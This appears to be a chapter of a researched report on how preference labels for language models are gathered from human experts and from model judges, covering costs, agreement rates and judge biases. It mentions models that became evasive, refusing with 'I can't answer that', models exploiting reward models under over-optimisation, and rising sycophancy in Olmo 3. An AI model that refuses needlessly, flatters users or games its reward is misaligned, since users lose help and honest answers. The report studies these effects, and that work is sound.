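However, different workforces can use the same grade differently. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's judges most often graded one of the two answers "better", while Translated's judges most often called a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their judges differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

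Judges also wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice, and longer comments on how helpful each answer was. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the choices, but a reviewer can use the reasons to tell whether judges read the answers and why they chose as they did.

### Second review and adjudication

Most projects collect several judgements per item and need a rule for combining them. For HelpSteer3, which collected three to five, Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the item if even those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five judges give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps the first three, averages them to −1.67 and records −2, which means the first answer is "better". The final score doesn't reflect the two specialists who preferred the second answer, one of them strongly. They may have been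 careless if the task was familiar, but on a new task they may have been the only people to spot a serious fault, and the rule discards their scores in either case.

Adjudication instead adds another reader. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, one expert reviews every label, a second reviews the cases that need another look, and a third settles disagreements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on detecting false medical statements made by models, recruited adjudicators from outside the original team. Employees and collaborators did the first round of annotation. The recruitment platform Prolific then supplied general practitioners, whose professional certificates Prolific says it reviews, and a separate group of fact-checkers.

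For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical comparisons from public datasets, where the labels mostly reflected the views of ordinary users, and had physicians judge each pair again three times. Individual physicians matched the original label only 60% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 then drafted a list of criteria to explain each majority choice. One physician corrected the list and another audited the corrections, repeating the process until both agreed. About three-quarters of the lists passed on the first round, and none needed more than three. The drafts may have been good, or busy reviewers may tend to accept a plausible draft.

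### Weekly batches and stale labels

A vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, and says a small one costs around $500,000. In the first weeks, the buyer and vendor find out where the instructions are unclear, and the buyer throws out much of the data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. Buyers must often reserve mathematics or coding annotators weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

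The timing of collection matters because annotators compare the outputs of a particular model. Suppose that early in training, most pairs contrast a wrong medical answer with a right one. The reward model learns to score the right one higher, and the language model improves. Now both answers are usually right, and they differ in whether a warning is useful or merely alarming. The old comparisons are still correct, but they don't cover that choice, and the current model would rarely write the wrong answers they contain.

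Meta collected comparisons from the latest Llama 2 version before each new round of tuning to keep its reward models accurate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for Llama 3. Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

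A new capability makes the problem worse. If it appears in the fifth week of a six-week contract, the first four batches contain no data on it, and the experts already hired may not have the right expertise to judge it.

### Other formats

Choosing between two answers is quick, but the choice doesn't record what was wrong with the loser.

In step-by-step marking, the judge marks each step of a solution. If a 20-step calculation goes wrong at the twelfth step, an overall verdict of "wrong" also penalises the first 11, while step marks show where the mistake is. But the judge has to make up to 20 decisions instead of one and must be able to follow every step. Some contractors write the steps themselves, producing a "reasoning trace". Writing in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, they explain how they reached an ideal answer.

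A corrected answer gives even more information because it shows what a better answer looks like. For part of the Llama 3 data, annotators edited the answer they had chosen, so the edited answer ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. This works only while people can improve on the model's answers. In OpenAI's tests, physicians could improve models' medical answers from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, the newest models were outscoring the physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, although doctors don't normally write answers in the style of a chatbot. Meta had reached a similar point with everyday requests in 2023. It compared 180 of its model's answers with answers written by annotators, found that the model's were often just as good, and moved its effort from writing answers to comparing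 them.

Experts can write down their reasons as criteria that others can apply. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 for testing medical answers rather than for training. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Together, the physicians had worked in 60 countries, and the conversations cover seven themes, such as emergencies. To check how reliably people could apply the criteria, OpenAI then had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that recur across many conversations.

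The successor, *HealthBench Professional*, is smaller and more heavily reviewed. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health benchmarks. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated the criteria for each example, in three phases, and OpenAI picked examples that were difficult for its current models. Criteria are expensive to write, but a model can then check thousands of answers against them, and developers also train on them. They are weaker for new behaviour because they can only include the virtues and faults that their writers thought of.

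Agent transcripts require the most work to judge, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces anything, and a harmful step in the middle may not show in the final result. Letting software check whatever it can is one way to save reading time. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has agents retrieve information and carry out tasks in simulated patient records. Its 100 cases have 670 checkpoints. A program verifies the state of the record, and graders apply written criteria to the reasoning and documentation.

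The documented collections report agreement in different ways:

| Collection | Judges | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 screened contractors | 33,207 prompts, with 4–9 answers ranked at a time | 72.6% between contractors |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 people, with degrees, work experience or fluency for specialist subjects | 40,476 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
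| HealthBench grading | 186 physicians | 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases |
| ClinAlign | 111 physicians | 7,034 pairs, each labelled three times | Unanimous on 55.2%; kappa 0.47 |

The HealthBench figures come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The figures for agreement between judges in HelpSteer3 and ClinAlign can't be compared fairly. Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer3's much higher figure partly to filtering, which removed outlying scores and the most disputed items. They also used a weighted kappa, which counts small differences on the scale as partial agreement.

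ClinAlign's figures can be converted to a pairwise agreement rate and compared with InstructGPT's. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of items and split two to one on the other 44.8%. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so two physicians picked at random agreed on 55.2% + 44.8%/3, or about 70% of items. That is slightly lower than the rate among OpenAI's contractors on general requests.

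### What a judgement costs

Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $24 an hour for 632.2 hours of work, a total of $15,172.80. That works out to $2.16 and about five and a half minutes for each of the 7,034 items. Every item needed three preference labels and at least two readings of the criteria. If the hours cover all of this work, each label or reading took about a minute. If they cover only the criteria, each reading took about two minutes. Either pace is fast for lists of criteria that typically had 7 to 20 entries.

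Other sources report much higher pay for the same amount of time. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) puts specialists' pay at $100 an hour or more. At $100, each item would cost $9. *The Newest Gig Economy* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026) gives $250 an hour for a dermatologist, or $22 an item. Clients also pay the vendor's share. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, so at these rates a client of a similar firm would pay around $13 or $34 an item.

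Long material costs far more to assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Their 109 assessments took 469 hours, or 4.3 hours each. At $100 an hour, each assessment would cost $430 before the vendor's share, nearly as much as 50 of the medical items. Reading an agent's work on a long project could easily take as long.

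### The trade in 2026

The main suppliers of skilled annotators include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. They recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers, but also chefs, private detectives and, in one advertisement, a specialist in the humour of young North American teenagers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes one of the highest advertised rates, an offer of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

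Few contractors can be earning such sums regularly. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes of work at $100 an hour, so either most of them work short days or many earn far less than the headline rates.

Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese-language report by Qiezi (2026) based on an article in The Information. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so losing one client can hurt Mercor's business. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model companies by 2030.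 In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software environments where agents can learn from results instead of ratings.

Contractors carry much of the risk when a client changes its mind. A former journalist, called Katya in the feature, joined a project on which several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. A later project was similar, but she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone the reporter interviewed at Mercor described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

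Time limits affect the data as well as the annotators. Chris, a television writer, feared losing his place if he was slow, so he switched off the monitoring software while he read instructions and worked unpaid once he had passed the limit. The recorded times therefore understate how long the work took. A manager who relies on them may conclude that the limit is generous and cut it again.

### Working for an unnamed client

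Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. They referred only to "the client". Contractors who find out the client's name are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues.

A company has good commercial reasons to keep the purpose of its data secret, since a list of its data purchases would show rivals what it plans to build. But judges often need to know the purpose to judge well. Katya's second project included rating whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. If the product was a language tutor, the chatbot should probably have corrected their mistakes, but in a general assistant constant correction would be tiresome. Judges who don't know which product they are rating have to guess, and they will give different ratings for tone because they guess differently.

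Detailed guidelines can make up for some of this, and OpenAI also answered its InstructGPT contractors' questions in a shared chat room. New capabilities are the hardest case because no guidelines exist yet, and the judges' questions are one of the few ways to find out what the guidelines should cover.

Preference data is better when judges don't know which company's model wrote an answer, because they can't favour that company. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to compare model judgements across different questions, the researchers wrote the questions and guidelines but had no contact with the 46 graduates who did the grading for $35 an hour. A separate team handled recruitment and quality control. This separation kept the researchers from influencing the verdicts, even unintentionally, and didn't require hiding what the work was for.

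Hiding the purpose from annotators plausibly does harm, but the evidence for this is testimony. A proper test would give two groups of experts the same items, tell only one group what the product is, and compare the labels.

### Chatbot output sold as human judgement

Data companies forbid contractors to use AI for their work, because clients are paying for human expertise. HelpSteer3's judges, for example, could search the web but not use chatbots. Some contractors use AI anyway, and The Lowdown Blog reports that Mercor contractors have been caught using it to critique AI output.

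In one case from the feature, a retail specialist had to invent inventory-dashboard tasks that a model would fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, pasted her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human.

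She had evaded two common defences. Monitoring software records what contractors do on their computers, but only while it is running, and reviewers who look for a chatbot's style can miss text that a chatbot has disguised. Projects also use attention checks, items with an obvious answer, and look for graders who often disagree with the others. The quality-control team for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* could exclude graders for failing attention checks or for frequent disagreement, and it removed one.

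Comparing judges' scores is a good way to catch carelessness but a poor way to catch chatbot use. If three of five judges ask the same chatbot for a verdict, their scores will probably be close together, and a rule that keeps the three closest scores will keep theirs and discard those of the two experts who did the work. The dataset will then look unusually reliable, although its labels are simulated feedback paid for at expert rates. Checks that don't depend on agreement, such as asking a judge to defend a verdict in a live conversation, take more of the experts' time.

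The retail specialist, whose job was to find out what the models could not do, asked the models themselves. Accounts like hers don't show how common the practice is, but the temptation is probably strongest on difficult, unfamiliar tasks with tight limits, where developers most need independent human judgement.

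## How do models generate preference labels, and where do these match human labels?

Many developers now ask models directly for preference labels, as some contractors do secretly when they paste their assignments into a chatbot. Asking a model directly costs the developer far less per label, and the developer knows which model gave the label and controls the instructions. In several experiments from 2022 to 2024, this worked about as well as paying people. However, those people were mostly crowdworkers and general contractors, and the tasks were ones that chatbots already did reasonably well.

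### Constitutional AI

Anthropic wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful text. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and had it rewrite its own answers:

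1. The researchers gave the model a request designed to provoke a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. They asked the model to criticise its answer under one of the principles. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They asked for a new answer without the harmful content. This one advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.
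4. They repeated the critique and revision with other principles, drawn at random, for four revisions per request.
5. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, plus ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference.

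The next stage was RLHF with a model as the judge. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers, A and B, to a harmful request. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The label was the probability that the feedback model gave to each answer, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, so the training data showed how close each choice was. This worked much better than recording only the preferred answer. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave almost all the probability to one answer, and the researchers got the best results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

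The feedback model labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the data.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison favoured the constitution. The contractors who supplied the older harmlessness labels tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", and the model trained on their labels became evasive. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection, a standard that the constitution reflected and the older labels did not. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. Model labelling did have a practical advantage, because Anthropic could change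 its standard by editing a page of principles and rerunning the labelling, whereas new human labels would have required another round of hiring.

### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They took public collections of human comparisons for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that the company's PaLM 2 Large language model gave to the same pairs of answers. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers had PaLM 2 Large label every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two results.

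Human evaluators, who did not take part in the training, gave these verdicts:

| Measure | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-labelled version preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% | – |
| Human-labelled version preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% | – |
| Model-labelled version preferred to the human-labelled one | 50% | 52% | – |
| Answers rated harmless: model labels | – | – | 88% |
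| Answers rated harmless: human labels | – | – | 76% |
| Answers rated harmless: starting model | – | – | 64% |

Model labels had a statistically significant advantage over human labels on harmlessness, but the small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At the 2026 prices Lambert gives, they cost closer to a hundredth as much.

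The labelling model matched the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human judge had been highly confident. In helpful dialogue, the model matched human labels on only about 69% of pairs even with the best instructions, yet models trained on either set of labels performed equally well. Many of the disagreements were probably noise, which averages out in training, so the percentage of matching labels is a poor predictor of training results.

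Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model and having the labelling model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the labeller was a copy of the model at the start of training. People still preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time, so a model can improve under its own judgement on this kind of task. On a fourth dataset, also of human preferences, neither human nor model labels produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers corrected for answer length.

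### What 85% agreement means

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known figure for agreement between a model judge and people. They had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with these judges 85% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (81%).

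Those percentages exclude ties, which include every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. On the first part of the questions, this left only 859 of 1,343 votes. When all votes are counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but both rates are much lower than when ties are excluded.

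Agreement also depended on how much the chatbots differed in quality. It was close to 100% when one was much better than the other and about 70% when they were closely matched. Developers who compare successive versions of the same model are usually closer to the second case.

People who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its explanation. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The study can't show whether GPT-4 had noticed things they missed or was persuasive without being right.

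Model judges also had biases. When Zheng and colleagues padded an answer by repeating its list in different words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also gave inconsistent judgments in 35% of cases when two very similar answers swapped places. Answer order can still affect newer judges. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test in which models compare mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second.

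### Did the feedback help, or just the stronger model?

In many RLAIF projects, the judge is much more capable than the model being trained, so it could also help by writing good answers for the weaker model to copy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the improvement came from the judging.

Open-model developers at the time often had GPT-3.5 write example answers and the stronger GPT-4 choose between answers. GPT-4's feedback raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points. Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4 write the example answers and dropped the feedback stage. These models did as well as or better than the ones trained with feedback, for every base model they tried. Adding GPT-4's feedback after training on its answers brought little or no further gain. The pattern was the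 same when Claude both wrote the answers and gave the feedback.

This result is surprising because the model that had acted as critic also graded the final answers, under the same instructions, which favoured feedback. The researchers illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that copies the teacher moves up to about the 80th, while one that learns from feedback on its own answers also improves but can't learn to prefer excellent answers that it never produces.

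Much of the early success of AI feedback in open models may therefore have come from indirectly copying a better model. Lee and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that copying doesn't explain all of it, because the labeller and student were identical, so there was no stronger model to copy.

If no model has a capability yet, the student has no model to copy. It can learn only from its own occasional successes, and the toy problem suggests that feedback could do better than imitation if some of those successes are good enough. But the critic in the toy problem had access to the true quality of every answer, which is uncertain for a new capability.

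Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People often write worse answers than the ones they would choose when comparing answers, so their comparisons provide information that their example answers lack.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can still fail when another model is trained hard against it. The trained model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation. Some of Anthropic's constitutional models, when trained for too long, became overly harsh or put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to provocative requests.

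*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a model in place of human labellers, because human labels would have cost too much. The reward model from the InstructGPT project supplied the preference labels, and its "gold" score was treated as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised answers against each one and tracked how the gold score changed.

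They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and took d as its square root. One method they tested was best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For this method, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which quality first improves, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

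| Answers to choose from | d | True quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The best-scoring answer out of ten is probably a good one, but a set of 60,000 is likely to include a few with some oddity that the reward model scores far too high, and one of those may be selected. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 answers, and its prediction held up at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

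Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than chance. That is discouraging for a new capability with only a small first batch of expert labels, although today's base models may need fewer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, helped no more than stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

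More labels help less than their low price might suggest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to a million, log M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, and the maximum gain rises by only about 22%. The formula also indicates when to stop: once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding much quality.

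Both studies used a large model to define true quality, so neither could detect that model's mistakes, whether or not people would make them too. A developer who trains on a model's labels and then evaluates with the same model has a bigger problem, because the curve may not show a decline at all.

### AlpacaFarm's deliberately unreliable judges

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human annotators so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. GPT-4 with a single set of instructions agreed with crowdworkers about as often as the crowdworkers agreed with one another, but its labels were much more consistent than theirs. Models trained and graded on GPT-4's preferences seemed to keep improving with more optimisation, whereas models trained on human labels and graded by humans improved at first and then got worse.

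Dubois and colleagues therefore made the simulation less reliable. They created 13 simulated annotators from different models, instructions and examples, and randomly reversed 25% of the labels used for training. If the annotators would originally choose answer A 90% of the time, A wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70% of the time, after the reversals. A is still the favourite, but the reward model learns from a weaker signal and makes more mistakes that training can exploit. With this noise, the simulation reproduced the rise and fall.

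The researchers also ranked eleven systems once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the systems were existing models, such as GPT-4, that the researchers had not trained. These differed greatly in quality, which made the ranking easier, and without them the correlation was 0.94. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

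However, a simulation that is good for choosing a method may be bad for training the final model. Human judges compared several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with an older OpenAI model, and preferred them at these rates:

| Training | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from GPT-4 with one set of instructions | 50% |
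| Example answers only | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

The noisy labels did not improve the model, and the consistent GPT-4 labels produced a little over half the gain that human labels did. This is less favourable to model labels than Lee and colleagues' result, in which model and human labels tied. Part of the human labels' lead may arise because the same small pool of crowdworkers, who preferred long answers, supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

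### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models now get much of their preference data from models. Olmo 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data in late 2025, is the best-documented case. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down its 260,000 preference pairs:

- For 125,000 pairs (48%), a GPT model judged the answers.
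- Another 125,000 had no judge. The developers took an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as the preferred one and an answer from a model with 0.6 billion as the rejected one.
- The remaining 10,000 were synthetic conversations with several turns.

The unjudged pairs rest on the crude assumption that the larger model usually writes the better answer. Even so, according to the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the two main kinds of pair improved different skills and worked best together. A clear contrast between the two answers also mattered. Simply using better models to write both answers did not improve the results.

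The Chinese company DeepSeek also used its own model as a judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that taking the majority of six verdicts raised the model's score on a standard test of judges from 87.0 to 89.6. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian-language model, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was the better judge of conversation, while a model from the Qwen family was better at judging mathematics and code.

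These disclosures don't show what the makers of the strongest closed models do. Lambert says the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA, which publishes more than most, mixes human preferences from Scale AI with feedback from models. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human feedback as the project grows.

Later work found side effects of model-made labels. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute whose preference labels all came from GPT-4o. Preference training moved Tülu 3's choice of brands about 8 percentage points closer to GPT-4o's, although the uncertainty is wide (2 to 14 points) and the comparison had to use a later release of GPT-4o. Olmo 3's tastes also shifted. When asked to choose a sauce, its 7-billion-parameter version named pesto in 27%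 of answers before preference training and 67% after it. Yet a search of the 260,000 pairs for requests for advice in the categories studied found almost no answers that named the favoured brands, so a developer checking the labels one by one would have been unlikely to spot the cause.

Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement also more than doubled during preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs alone, so the model judge was not the main cause.

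### Where substitution has worked

The successes came on familiar tasks, such as summarising a post or answering an everyday question, where the judging models were trained on vast amounts of relevant text. Lee and colleagues found that giving the labelling model worked examples slightly reduced how often its labels matched human ones on summaries and helpful dialogue. They suggest that the model may already have understood those tasks well enough without examples. A model is less likely to understand a new capability that well.

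Model labels did best on harmlessness, where people could state much of the standard in a few sentences. Anthropic's 16 principles overlapped heavily, and using more of them didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores, which suggests that a short instruction can cover most of the standard. The standards of a senior surgeon or an experienced editor probably can't be condensed that far.

Model labels are also a better substitute for human ones when judging an answer is easier than producing it, which is less dependably true for models than for people. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten mathematics problems, each in two orders, and it accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Some were elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 solved each problem first and was then given its own solution as a reference,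 the failures fell to three. This method requires the judge to be able to do the task itself, and it may not be able to when the capability is new. Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for replacing human labels, still wanted trained human experts to be the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

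## Can a model judge work that it could not have produced?

A judge doesn't always need to be able to do the work it judges. Lean could confirm that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is valid, even though it cannot invent one. Being able to do the work isn't always enough either. GPT-4 approved wrong answers to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Still, a model's ability to do a task is a strong clue to whether it can judge the results, because where no proof checker exists, model judges tend to do much worse on tasks they can't do themselves. A developer with a new model needs to know how much worse model judges do on such tasks, and how many expert verdicts would correct for the errors.

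### Questions that the judge gets wrong itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that can't answer a question is also poor at marking answers to it without a reference answer. Experts in business and finance wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set used by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees then marked each answer as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict.

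Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test they saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. They did this with no reference answer, with a reference that the judge had written itself, and with one that a person had written. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by kappa, depended heavily on whether it had answered the question correctly when it took the test:

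| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Writing its own reference helped GPT-4o a great deal on questions it could answer. It didn't help on the others, where kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14, a drop within the margin of error. Overall kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.64, so a developer who looked only at that figure might have concluded that the method worked on both kinds of question.

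A weak judge with a good reference can beat a stronger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 on single answers and 0.56 on pairs when it had the human references, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for GPT-4o without any. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference first, it still scored lower than Qwen on single answers, at 0.52, but higher on pairs, at 0.64. The analysts also had the human references when they marked the answers, so some of their agreement with a judge given the same references would remain even if the references were wrong.

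The references mattered because they were correct, not because people had written them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, references that it wrote and people verified worked about as well as human-written ones. A subtly wrong reference was worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent. An expert may therefore be able to check a model's reference answer instead of writing one, which is often quicker.

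None of this helps when a capability has no reference outputs, because nobody knows the answer. The judge is then in the same position as GPT-4o in the first row of the table, and the developer can't tell which column applies.

JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark by Tan and colleagues, uses pairs of answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. According to Krumdick and colleagues, models did very poorly on it even when they wrote their own reference answers first. Newer models can solve far harder problems and should find these questions easier to judge, since the test stays the same as models improve. A high score shows that a judge can handle work now within its reach, but developers most need help with work at the edge of what any model can do.

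*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found a similar result in legal work. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a model graded the exam answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The study can't show how much of that difference came from a lack of legal knowledge and how much from unfamiliarity with the examiners' standards, and all three models are now old.

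### What the judge gets to see

Some of a model judge's failures look like a lack of ability but come from a lack of information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A model judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range per square foot.

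Even a more intelligent judge could not have found that mistake from the reply alone. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI company Hosho, tested how much the missing material matters by giving three judges the same outputs with and without their sources. On one dataset of factual claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that a judge catches and the share of sound items that it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the sources scored higher than the best judge without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

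In the same study, researchers built a checker around a small entailment model, which only determines whether one statement follows from another. The model writes no text, so it could not have produced the work it judged. On answers that stayed close to their source, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, slightly more than a language model that had the source (91.5%), and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their source, it did little better than guessing.

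Kumar and colleagues' results also qualify the advice to give the judge a reference answer. References helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article cancelled 82% of the precision gained by supplying the article. The judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Much expert work, such as a treatment plan or a legal brief, also has many acceptable versions, so a single expert's answer could mislead a judge in the same way.

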